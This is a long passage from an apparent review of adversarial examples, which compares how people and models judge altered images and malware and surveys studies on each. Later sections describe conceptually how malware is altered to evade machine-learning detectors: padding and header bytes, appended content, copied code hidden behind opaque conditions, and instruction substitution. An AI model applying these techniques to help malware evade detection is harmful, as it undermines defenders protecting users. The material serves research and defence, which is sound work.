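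Larger training collections have narrowed the gap between models and people only slowly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, against visible changes such as overlaid geometric patterns. Ten times as much training data was associated with a drop of only about 3 percentage points in the attacks' success rate. Six people who saw one type of altered picture stayed above 93% accuracy. Some models trained on smaller but carefully selected collections did better than models trained on far more data.

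Deciding whether a program is harmful is very different from naming the animal in a picture, though, because nobody can see what a program does by glancing at its bytes. Analysts also use surface signs, such as unreadable code or an unknown publisher, to decide what to examine more closely. Studies that rank the features analysts and classifiers rely on are a more direct test than image studies of whether models rely on signs that people ignore.

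The premise that a human analyst would not be fooled is most convincing when the analyst investigates. But the analyst's advantage then comes from better evidence, and a detector given the same evidence might share some of that advantage.

### How small changes add up

Even if all three premises hold, the attack fails unless the features the attacker can change carry enough weight to push the score past the threshold. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a condition for the simplest case, in which the model and the true rule are both linear, meaning each compares a weighted sum with a threshold. An adversarial example exists if the input is further from the true rule's boundary than from the model's, because the attacker can then cross the model's boundary without reaching the true one.

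Goodfellow and colleagues showed why a model's boundary can be so close to an ordinary input. Suppose that a linear model has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m, and that the attacker may change each input by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight and increases every input that has a negative one. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score moves by ε × m × n. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and changes of 0.05 each:

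10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

One input contributes only 0.0005 to this total. With 100 inputs and the same weights, the score would move by 0.05.

The changes are effective because the attacker chooses the direction of each one. If the attacker raised or lowered each of the 10,000 inputs at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.05, a hundredth as far. This helps explain why a model can handle random noise well and still fail against an attack of the same size.

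The example assumes that weights stay the same size as inputs are added, but they may well shrink. If the model with 100 inputs had weights of 0.1, which would give it the same sum of squared weights as the smaller model, its score would move by 0.5. That is ten times as far as the smaller model's score would move, down from a hundred times in the example.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% after they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range in the most damaging direction. A person could still read the altered digits. The same kind of change made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of digits from all ten classes. Adding random noise of the same size to the network's training digits reduced that error rate only to 86.2%.

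Attacks that recalculate the best direction after each small step do better than attacks that calculate it only once. If neural networks were as close to linear as this explanation requires, recalculating wouldn't help. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) take the improvement as a sign that curvature matters too.

The arithmetic also requires an attacker who can nudge thousands of inputs independently. Spammers instead add a few dozen words that each have a sizeable effect. If a malware detector is built from decision trees, as the EMBER2024 model is, its output changes only when a feature crosses a cut-off value, so many tiny changes may have no effect.

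### The dimension of a model's classes

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation based on everything that a network would accept as, say, a cat. For a class c, they define the network's "perceptual manifold" as the set

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where x is a picture written as D pixel values between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the network's confidence that it belongs to the class. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D is 3,072.

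Nobody can list all the pictures in such a set, so Salvatore and colleagues drew samples from it. They started with random noise, adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence in the class, and stopped once it passed 0.9. Then they measured how much the finished samples varied in each of D perpendicular directions. If λ₁ to λ_D are these amounts of variation, the participation ratio is

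(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and k if it is spread equally over k directions, so it serves as a count of the dimensions the set actually occupies.

For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gave similar results, even when the caption was a meaningless string of letters.

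Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so these figures imply that the network confidently accepts vastly more pictures as cats than a person would. Most of its "cats" look like noise. A set that extends in nearly every direction also passes close to nearly every picture, including photographs of dogs. Salvatore and colleagues illustrated this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid of dimension d. Part of the expected squared distance from a random picture to the set is then

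(D − d) / 6.

For D = 3,072, this is about 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060. The rest of the distance depends on the size of the ellipsoid.

If the explanation is right, networks that resist attack should have lower-dimensional classes. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly when strong attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios. The most robust networks, which correctly classified about 70% of pictures under attack, had ratios of about 250, still about 25 times the ratio for photographs. In their lowest-dimensional classes, a few of the samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

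The human half of the comparison is weaker because Salvatore and colleagues measured it from photographs in the datasets and did not ask anyone which pictures they would accept. People also recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours and through noise, so the set of pictures they would accept is larger than any collection of photographs.

The sampling method may also account for part of the correlation. Random noise varies in almost every direction, and a slight change to it is enough to make a fragile network classify it as a cat. The resulting samples stay close to the original noise, so they produce a high ratio. Nobody trained the 18 networks specifically to lower this dimension, so the comparison does not show that lowering it would make a network robust.

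### Where the explanations conflict

Several of these explanations can be true together. Non-robust features may explain the weights a model learns, and the way small effects add up may explain how an attacker exploits those weights. One detector can also rely on both shortcuts and non-robust features, but they need different remedies. Better training data can remove a shortcut, because the sign no longer predicts the label, but it will not remove a non-robust feature that predicts the label in any fair sample.

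Researchers disagree mainly about whether high dimension alone can explain adversarial examples. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved for an artificial dataset that any model's ordinary error rate limits how far the average input can be from the nearest mistake. On this view, most inputs are close to a mistake even when mistakes are rare, and non-robust features aren't needed to explain why.

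Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that the content of the data also matters. They rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network that already resisted attack. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a more resistant network, although the number of pixels was the same. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on such pictures classified 42.2% of pictures correctly when an attack could change each pixel value by 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, and almost none of the benefit remained.

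Salvatore and colleagues also reject the number of pixels as the explanation, since it was the same for all 18 of their CIFAR-10 networks. They argue that non-robust features alone are not enough to explain the problem either, because robust networks accept a smaller set of pictures overall. Ilyas and colleagues' theory does not predict that shrinkage, but it does not rule it out. Tanay and Griffin (2016) propose another explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. As Salvatore and colleagues summarise it, the model's boundary tilts so that it lies close to the data in directions in which the data hardly vary.

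The experiments on non-robust features and on the dimension of classes all used images. The argument that small effects add up holds for any linear model, but Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on images too. Shortcut learning has the most direct support in security, because Arp and colleagues, Mohammed and Zhang, and Fomin all found it in security data.

In security, whether a feature is non-robust depends on what Δ contains, and therefore on who is attacking and what they need to achieve. The delay between packets, for example, can be non-robust against someone quietly copying files over several weeks, because they can easily change it, but robust against someone who has to flood a server with requests, because they may hardly be able to change it.

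## How people and models judge the same inputs in experiments

*Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) was the first published experiment to compare the evidence that malware analysts and malware classifiers use to judge the same programs. It used an online game to make the comparison. Image researchers have run more experiments of this kind, and some of their results suggest that alterations aimed at a model can also affect people, contrary to a common assumption.

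### A game in which players paid for evidence

All 110 players in the game received the same 20 Windows programs, 11 of them malicious. The 72 novices were students with some training in malware analysis but no working experience. Most of the 38 experts worked in the security industry.

For each program, the player started with a blank report and could open up to 15 sections, such as the program's network traffic, the files it had changed, or the text found inside it. A correct answer earned 20 points minus one for each section opened, not counting empty sections. A wrong answer earned nothing. Players had an hour for all 20 programs. Because opening sections lowered the possible score, players had a reason to start with the ones they expected to be most useful.

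Experts classified an average of 16.1 of the 20 programs correctly and novices 13.7, while guessing would give about 10. Nobody classified all 20 correctly. Experts took 29 minutes and novices 44. Both groups opened about four sections per program, and mostly the same ones, so the experts' advantage seems to come from how they read the evidence rather than which evidence they chose.

On average, experts flagged 2.3 of the 9 harmless programs as malicious and missed 1.7 of the 11 malicious ones. A detector that flagged a quarter of all harmless files would be useless for screening a network, but analysts usually see only files already marked as suspicious, and Aonzo and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases.

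Most experts misjudged three of the programs. One was a virus that inserts itself into other files, and another was a harmless component of a video game. The third was a harmless tool that Aonzo and colleagues had written. It opened websites when the user pressed certain keys, so it had to intercept keystrokes, as password-stealing programs do.

### Similar scores from different evidence

Aonzo and colleagues then trained two models on 21,944 reports of the same kind: a random forest that combined the votes of 500 decision trees, and a convolutional neural network, a design best known for image recognition. Half of the reports described malware submitted between 2018 and 2020 to VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus products. The other half described harmless software that the researchers had installed on a clean Windows computer. The models received only 13 of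 the 15 sections. The researchers left out the antivirus verdicts and submission history because they had used them to choose and label the training files.

On reports not used in training, each model ranked a random malicious program above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. In the game, the random forest classified 17 programs correctly and the neural network 16, about the same as the average expert. The models received all 13 sections, whereas the experts typically opened about four.

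The models and the experts mostly failed on different programs. Both models missed adware that contacted a malicious web address. Every expert who classified it correctly had looked at its network traffic. Players could look up such an address online, which the models could not do, but Aonzo and colleagues have no record of which players did. Both models also flagged a harmless tool that reads many files to show what is filling up a disk. The keystroke tool was the only program that both a model (the random forest) and most of the experts misclassified.

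The game contained one program that resembled an evasion attempt, a piece of spyware compressed with a packer. The neural network missed it but detected an unpacked version of the same spyware. The random forest detected both. This is a single case, and nobody had packed the program to evade either model.

Aonzo and colleagues compared the evidence behind the verdicts by ranking the report's sections. They ranked them by how often the experts opened each one and, for the models, by Shapley values, which measure how much a feature contributes to the output on average when it is added to different combinations of the other features. The table leaves out antivirus verdicts, which the experts often consulted but the models never saw.

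| Section of the report | Random forest | Neural network | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic (behaviour) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Processes started or stopped (behaviour) | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Files read, written or deleted (behaviour) | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Digital signature (file) | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Changes to Windows settings (behaviour) | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Background services (behaviour) | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Imported functions (file) | 9 | 12 | 7 |
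| Text found in the file (file) | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Header data (file) | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Mutexes, used to coordinate running code (behaviour) | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Code libraries loaded while running (behaviour) | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| Layout of the file's sections (file) | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Embedded resources (file) | 1 | 1 | 13 |

Embedded resources (the icons, menus and other data stored inside a program) ranked first in importance for both models and last for the experts. The processes a program starts ranked second for the experts and last for both models. The two models' rankings have a correlation of 0.72, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The experts' ranking has a correlation of −0.35 with the random forest's and −0.42 with the neural network's. With only 13 sections, these negative correlations could easily arise by chance, but they provide no evidence that experts and models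 rank the sections similarly.

The sign the models relied on most is informative. Aonzo and colleagues found that malware often hides another program, or a large block of raw data, among its resources. One malicious program in the game did this, but 96% of the experts who classified it correctly never opened the resources section, because they had enough evidence without it. People may therefore ignore even a sign they would have understood, because they reach a verdict first.

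The two rankings also measure different things. An expert who stops after four sections gives a low rank to whatever they would have read next, however informative it is. The models' ranking depends partly on how Aonzo and colleagues turned reports into numbers, and 83% of the training reports lacked at least one kind of behaviour, which made behaviour less useful to the models. The harmless files came from a single source, so the models may have learned to recognise that source, as the Android detectors studied by Arp and colleagues did.

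### Giving the models only what the experts had seen

To test the models on the experts' more limited evidence, Aonzo and colleagues retrained both on the five sections the experts used most, and then on the top seven, again leaving out the antivirus sections. The restricted models still did well on ordinary test reports, ranking a malicious program above a harmless one 94–97% of the time.

The researchers then replayed the games of the five most successful experts. They kept only the rounds in which the expert had used only the restricted set, which left 8 programs for the five-section models and 13 for the seven-section ones. Each model received the sections the expert had opened. The software filled in the most common value from the data for any section the expert had left closed.

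| | Five sections | Seven sections |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4 of 8 | 5 of 13 |
| Neural network | 3 of 8 | 5 of 13 |
| Experts | 8 of 8 | 13 of 13 |

The gap between the experts and the models is large, but Aonzo and colleagues overstate the result by calling the models' performance worse than guessing, because someone tossing a coin would get five or fewer of 13 right about 29% of the time. The experts' perfect scores are also partly due to selection, since the researchers picked these five experts for their success in the same game.

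The models were at a further disadvantage because the software filled closed sections with typical values, which might be false for the program in question. The experts rarely used more than three sections, so much of a model's input was filled in this way. The experts knew which sections they hadn't read, but the models couldn't distinguish filled-in values from observed ones. The replay therefore shows that these two models perform poorly on incomplete reports. A model trained on reports with missing sections might do better.

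The study used only 20 programs, and its training malware dates from 2018 to 2020. It supports the claim that experts and models can reach similar accuracy using different evidence. However, nobody altered a program to lower either model's score, so the study doesn't measure how often experts would recognise malware altered to evade a model.

### A proposal to test inserted code

The 2024 proposal by Soi and colleagues comes closer to an evasion attack. They planned to show about 100 students and professionals short pieces of Android code, some containing the kind of do-nothing code that attackers add to evade detectors, such as calculations whose results are never used or branches that can never run.

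Participants would first say whether a code sample contained useless code and then explain which part led to their answer. Most of the samples would be in Java, which analysts usually read, instead of the lower-level form that attackers usually modify. The proposal describes the design and the researchers' expectations but contains no results.

Even a high success rate in such a survey would not establish how well analysts resist evasion. Participants asked to look for useless code will probably find more of it than analysts reading a whole app for other reasons. Analysts who recognise useless code also still have to decide whether the program is harmful.

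### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Pictures make it easier to test whether people share a model's weaknesses, because each person can judge hundreds of them and researchers can control every alteration exactly. Elsayed and colleagues showed people each picture for about 63 milliseconds. To make the alterations as likely as possible to affect people, they designed each one to mislead ten neural networks at once and blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye blurs whatever is away from the centre of view.

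Elsayed and colleagues changed pixel values in pictures by 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. Such a large change could cause mistakes just by making the picture harder to see, so as a control they also added the same alteration upside down. The upright alterations fooled two further networks 57–89% of the time, while the upside-down ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later reported that the upright alterations raised people's error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the control.

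The control doesn't rule out every simpler explanation. An upright alteration is fitted to the picture, so it may cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this by showing pictures for which both available answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the label the alteration favoured more often than chance. Hiding parts of an aeroplane would not explain this result.

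Some of the original effect may still come from hidden detail. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, people usually named the right animal, but they made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Another way to compare people and models is to ask people to predict a model's mistakes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. The first of their eight experiments used 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Participants chose between the network's label and a random one from the same set, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

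In a harder version, people chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) showed that this figure is misleading, because a participant could count as agreeing with the network after matching it on just two of the 48 pictures. By the same method, 45% of blindfolded participants would seem to agree. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing.

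Dujmović and colleagues also found that how often people agreed with the network depended heavily on the other labels they could choose. One pattern contained a glowing orange curve, which the network had labelled "volcano". People can easily pick "volcano" over an unrelated object, but it is much harder when the other choices are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also look like a glowing curve. When the alternatives were chosen in this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. When the other three labels were random, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The network chose from 1,000 labels and gave its choice with over 99% confidence.

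In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made their own noise-like pictures and found that people agreed with the network no more often than chance. People can therefore see some of the features that influence a network, such as colour and curvature, but those features rarely lead them to a single answer.

Abstract patterns are also an imperfect test of evasion, because they have no true identity for a person to recognise. Zhou and Firestone ran a closer test using handwritten digits altered to make a network classify them as different digits. They asked people to guess the network's answer. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that people matched it 16% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

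Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. The networks they studied had to choose a label from a fixed list, as did the participants in most of the experiments, so their answers could not show this difference. An analyst, by contrast, can answer "this resembles ordinary software, but I don't think it is".

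### Small shifts when people have time to look

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether alterations to a picture would still influence people who had unlimited time to view it. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. In one experiment, the copies were altered towards objects that the picture didn't show, so one copy of a picture of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The omelette gave people no reason to prefer either copy, so even a weak influence from the alterations could show up in their choices.

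Across three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants tended to favour the same copy as the networks. On average, they chose it about 54% of the time in one experiment and about 56% in the other two. This preference grew with the size of the alteration but was detectable even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 out of 255. At that size, in the experiment with unrelated objects, people chose the expected copy 52% of the time, while a neural network not used to create the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time.

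The question is odd because neither omelette looks like a cat, and participants may have interpreted it in different ways. But when Veerabadran and colleagues instead asked which copy looked more like a truck, people's choices shifted accordingly. A general preference for the clearer or less distorted copy would not explain that shift.

The forced choice reveals a tiny influence, but it doesn't show that people mistake the object for something else. A person can find one omelette very slightly more cat-like and still be certain that both are omelettes. The same researchers found that people made few errors when asked to name the object in an altered picture, even when pixel values had changed by up to 16.

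How strongly an alteration influences people also depends on the type of network used to make it. Veerabadran and colleagues compared alterations made with convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring areas, with those made with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. People chose the self-attention versions as more like the target about 60% of the time. Those versions followed the edges in the original picture more closely.

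### Alterations that do change what people see

Alterations can affect people much more when they are designed using a network that is itself hard to fool. Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool by training it on altered inputs with their correct labels. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained this way to design new alterations. They showed people each altered image for 200 milliseconds, with nine animal categories to choose from.

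With the largest image alterations tested, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size made using an ordinarily trained network had little effect. In follow-up tests, varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

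Gaziv and colleagues limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures to 30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such work, the typical change was about 8% of the range. That distance is small compared with the distance between two ordinary photographs. People's judgements held up well against random changes of this size, but the attack succeeded on people because its changes added up to something recognisable.

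These results show that small alterations can influence people's judgments, though those judgments weren't necessarily wrong. If an alteration adds a dog's ears and muzzle to a picture of a cat, "dog" may be a fair description of the new picture. Elsayed and colleagues had already warned that researchers trying to fool people who have no time limit will need a source for the correct answer other than people's own labels.

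When a model stops relying on non-robust features, the changes that still mislead it seem to be mostly ones that people also notice and interpret. Such changes are of little use to an attacker who wants the model to fail without the human seeing anything unusual.

### Resistant models still disagree with people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether four image classifiers that had received adversarial training classify pictures as people do. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for example where one chose "lion" and the other "race car". They collected 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with no time limit. Ten people judged each picture.

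Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to expose its disagreements with another classifier. The design partly determined this result. Whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two classifiers being compared had to match it, so the average across all four had to be about 50%. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier with human-like judgement would have scored about 86–88%. None of the four came close, even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer.

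Seventeen other adversarially trained classifiers provide a fairer comparison because they played no part in creating the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The 14-percentage-point gap is therefore not just a result of people disagreeing among themselves. The classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, and those that resisted attacks best agreed with people no more often than the others did.

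Agreement on ordinary photographs would presumably be higher, since Reznik and colleagues deliberately chose pictures that divide classifiers. Their pictures also came from a generator rather than from slight alterations to photographs. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer stable close to its training pictures, but gives it no direct guidance about unfamiliar pictures further away. Their results can therefore be compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, because a model can share some of people's sensitivities near ordinary photographs but, for unfamiliar pictures, draw the line between two objects in a different place than people do.

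### From a slight influence to a wrong verdict

The same alteration can affect a person's choices but rarely change their verdict, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose people add up the evidence for and against an answer, with random variation that follows a bell curve, and choose the side with more evidence. If the other evidence is evenly balanced, as it roughly was in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment, an alteration that leads people to choose the expected answer 52% of the time corresponds to a push of 0.05 standard deviations.

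Suppose that the other evidence favours the correct answer by two standard deviations. The person would be wrong 2.3% of the time without the push and 2.6% of the time with it. The network's 85.3% corresponds to a push of about 1.05 standard deviations, which would raise the error rate from 2.3% to about 17%. The real figures will differ, because the other evidence won't affect people and networks equally, but an influence still produces a wrong verdict only if it outweighs the person's other evidence.

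Brief viewing weakens the other evidence, and Gaziv and colleagues strengthened the push from the alteration. An analyst with enough time can counter both by gathering more evidence, such as a program's network traffic. This protects the analyst only if the new evidence is sound and can't be altered in the same way. Evidence can also mislead without tampering, as the keystroke tool did in the malware game.

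An attacker may also not need a large effect. A shift of two percentage points is of little use against one analyst, but it could be useful across a million recipients. User studies of phishing are the way to examine such small effects.

Researchers can't estimate analysts' error rate from experiments on pictures, partly because the correct label for a picture is usually the one people give it. To measure that rate, they would have to give analysts working malware altered to evade a detector, along with harmless programs for comparison, and check the analysts' verdicts against what the programs do.

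## Changing a program's file without changing what it does

Most changes to a program's bytes stop it from running, so an attacker may work out exactly which feature values would get past a detector and still have no working program with those values.

### From a list of numbers back to a program

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally describes the gap between changing a program's measured features and changing the program itself. Let z be a program, φ the procedure that measures its features, and x = φ(z) the list of numbers it produces. An attack in feature space looks for a change δ that makes the detector score x + δ as harmless. An attack in problem space has to produce a real program, z′, and the detector scores φ(z′).

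The attacker therefore needs a program whose features are x + δ. Finding one is called the inverse mapping problem. Software can easily compute φ, but nobody has a formula for reversing it. Many programs share the same list of features. For example, a feature that records only whether an app contains a certain web address does not specify where in the app the address belongs. Other lists match no program, such as one that combines a file size of 10 kilobytes with 20 kilobytes of code inside the file. Attackers also cannot make the tiny adjustments that work on pictures, since a program either contains a function call or does not.

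Adding one feature also tends to change others. Suppose an attacker wants a malicious app to contain a function call that is common in harmless apps. The call needs valid inputs, and it may need extra code libraries or another permission. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features. If η stands for them, the finished program has the features

φ(z′) = x + δ + η.

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any score above 0. A malicious app scores 2.0, and the attacker plans to add features with a total weight of −2.5, which would lower the score to −0.5. If the added code also needs a permission with a weight of 0.8, the modified app scores 0.3 and the detector still flags it. Such side effects can also lower the score, but they are hard to predict because the same code can have different side effects in different programs.

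Attackers get around the problem in two main ways. Some calculate the ideal feature change and then build the nearest real program they can. Others start from real programs, modify them, and keep the changes that lower the detector's score, as the software did in the PDF experiments Evans described. In preliminary experiments with one set of Android features, *PAD* (2023) found that side effects did not noticeably weaken attacks.

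The problem is milder for networks that read raw bytes, because changing one unused byte leaves the others unchanged. But such a network first converts each byte into a short list of numbers, and the attacker's calculation may produce a list that matches no byte. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which byte 0 corresponds to (1, 2) and byte 1 to (1, 5). If the calculation produces (1, 4.5), the attacker has to use byte 1, the closest match, and may lose some of the effect.

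Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if an attack in feature space exists under the corresponding limits. A feature-space attack guarantees a real one only if the attacker can make every permitted feature change in a real program. Success in feature space alone may therefore overstate the danger. By their count, only about 40 of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning in the preceding six years focused on malware, and many of those considered attacks only in feature space.

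### Four constraints on a change

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on altering a program. The attacker must have a way to make the change automatically (available transformations). The program must still do what it did before (preserved behaviour). It must look realistic to a person examining it (plausibility). The change must also survive any cleaning by other software before the model scores the file (robustness to preprocessing).

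The change must preserve the program's behaviour, which rules out the most obvious option, deleting whatever looks malicious. No general procedure can determine whether two programs always behave alike, so researchers check subtler changes by comparing the original and modified programs on a set of tests. Passing is good evidence only for the parts of the program that the tests run.

The table shows how the constraints apply to four changes that meet this first requirement. The plausibility judgements are the least certain because they depend on who looks and how closely.

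| Change | Can the attacker make it? | Is behaviour preserved? | Does it look plausible? | Does it survive preprocessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding bytes after the end of the program | Yes, easily | Yes | Doubtful, because nothing in the program uses them | No, software can cut them off |
| Requesting a permission that the app never uses | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, if the permission does not suit the app | No, software can find and remove it |
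| Adding code from a harmless app that never runs | Yes, with special tools | Yes | Better, because the code is real | Only if software cannot tell that the code never runs |
| Replacing instructions with equivalent ones | Yes, in most of the code | Yes, if the tool makes no mistakes | Usually | Mostly, although software can rewrite some code in a standard form |

The constraints can conflict, as Pierazzi and colleagues found when they attacked Android malware detectors. They copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The copied code must never run if the app's behaviour is to stay the same, but cleaning software removes code that obviously never runs. They therefore placed it behind conditions that are always false but hard for analysis software to resolve. These conditions were the only artificial code in the altered apps, so they were the part most likely to look odd to a person.

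The white-box attack targeted DREBIN, a linear model based on which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. It was trained on part of a collection of about 170,000 apps. Every altered app the researchers managed to build evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which their code-copying tool failed.

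Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone, which shows that the apps were not obviously broken. Their evidence that the apps look plausible is weaker. They argue that the apps look realistic because the copied code comes from real software, but they did not ask analysts whether it looked out of place.

### Unused space in the file

A Windows program file begins with headers that describe it, followed by sections that hold its code and data. Compilers start each section at a multiple of a fixed size and fill the gap before it with zeros. The file also keeps an old header for DOS, Microsoft's operating system before Windows. Demetrio and colleagues note that modern Windows needs only two of that header's fields. Attackers can overwrite much of the zero padding and the unused header fields without affecting the program.

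A network that reads raw bytes treats the bytes in the gaps between a file's sections like any others, so changing them can change its score. But the space is limited. The gaps came to about 2,000 bytes on average in the files that Suciu, Coull and Johns attacked in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018). Changing these bytes would have little or no effect on a detector that uses broader measurements, such as the functions a program imports.

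An analyst who ran the altered program would see it behave exactly as the original did. An analyst who inspected the raw bytes might notice data where there are normally zeros, but would need a reason to look there. In the malware game that Aonzo and colleagues ran, the layout of a file's sections was among the evidence that experts consulted least.

### Added content

Attackers can change more of what a detector measures if they add material, such as bytes at the end of the file, a new section, or entries for functions that the program never calls. These additions affect the file's size, its text and its list of imported functions, among other features.

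Bytes added after the end of a program are also easier to find. Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* that checking the file's header or section table, which record where the program's contents should be, can reveal the simplest additions. In the sample they examined, the bytes added by their own attack consisted of a few values repeated many times. An analyst would see a repetitive block that no code refers to. That alone does not prove malice, since installers also store data after the end of the program.

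The best-known bypass of a commercial product worked by adding content to malicious files. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reported that CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a trained model, was strongly biased towards classifying files as safe if they resembled a particular video game. When they added text from the game to 384 malicious files, close to 90% got past the model. Cylance disputed that this was a universal bypass and released a fix.

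In the Cylance case, the product gave the game's text enough weight to outweigh everything else in the file. An analyst might have found the text puzzling, but would have had no reason to conclude from it that a password-stealing program was harmless.

### Equivalent instructions

A processor can often do the same job in several ways. For example, subtracting −16 from a number gives the same result as adding 16, but the two instructions consist of different bytes. In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021) altered malware by replacing instructions with equivalent ones and by reordering instructions. They also moved stretches of code to another part of the file and filled the space it left with instructions that have no overall effect. Their tools could alter 89% of a program's functions on average.

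These changes affect the code itself, so a defender cannot remove them just by blanking out the unused parts of the file. They change the input to a network that reads the file's bytes, but may barely change the input to a detector that looks only at imported functions or readable text.

Most of the replacement instructions would look ordinary to an analyst reading the code. Jumps to distant parts of the file and operations that cancel each other out are more suspicious, but some legitimate software contains them too. Lucas and colleagues adapted tools that other researchers had built to protect programs by making each copy slightly different.

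To check whether altered programs still behaved the same way, the researchers tested ten harmless ones by hand and ran the built-in tests of an altered stress-testing tool. They also ran ten malicious programs in a sealed environment before and after alteration, and each program tried to reach the same network addresses and files both times. Many such studies check less than this, although these tests covered only a small share of the altered files.

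### Attacks on byte-reading networks, 2018–2021

Most of these attacks targeted MalConv, a network that Edward Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017. It reads up to the first two megabytes of a file, divides them into blocks of 500 bytes, and compares each block with 128 learned patterns. It keeps only the strongest match for each pattern, so at most 128 of about 4,200 blocks can influence the score, and their positions don't matter.

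Suciu and colleagues identified this design as a weakness. If an added block matches a pattern more strongly than any block of the original program, it replaces the contribution of the best-matching original block. The malicious code is still in the file, but some of it no longer counts towards the score.

In 2018, Kolosnjaji and colleagues published one of the first attacks on MalConv. With white-box access, they added up to 10,000 bytes to each of 200 malicious files and adjusted those bytes over up to 20 rounds. The altered files evaded the network 60% of the time, while adding random bytes had little effect. An addition of 10,000 bytes is about 3% of the average file, which had about 340,000 bytes. They reported the change as less than 1% because they measured it against the network's whole input, which includes the empty space after a short file.

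They also warned that their small training set might have made evasion easier. The network missed about 15% of malware even without an attack, and they picked their 200 files at random from those small enough to alter. Some of the 60% may therefore have been files the network would have missed unaltered.

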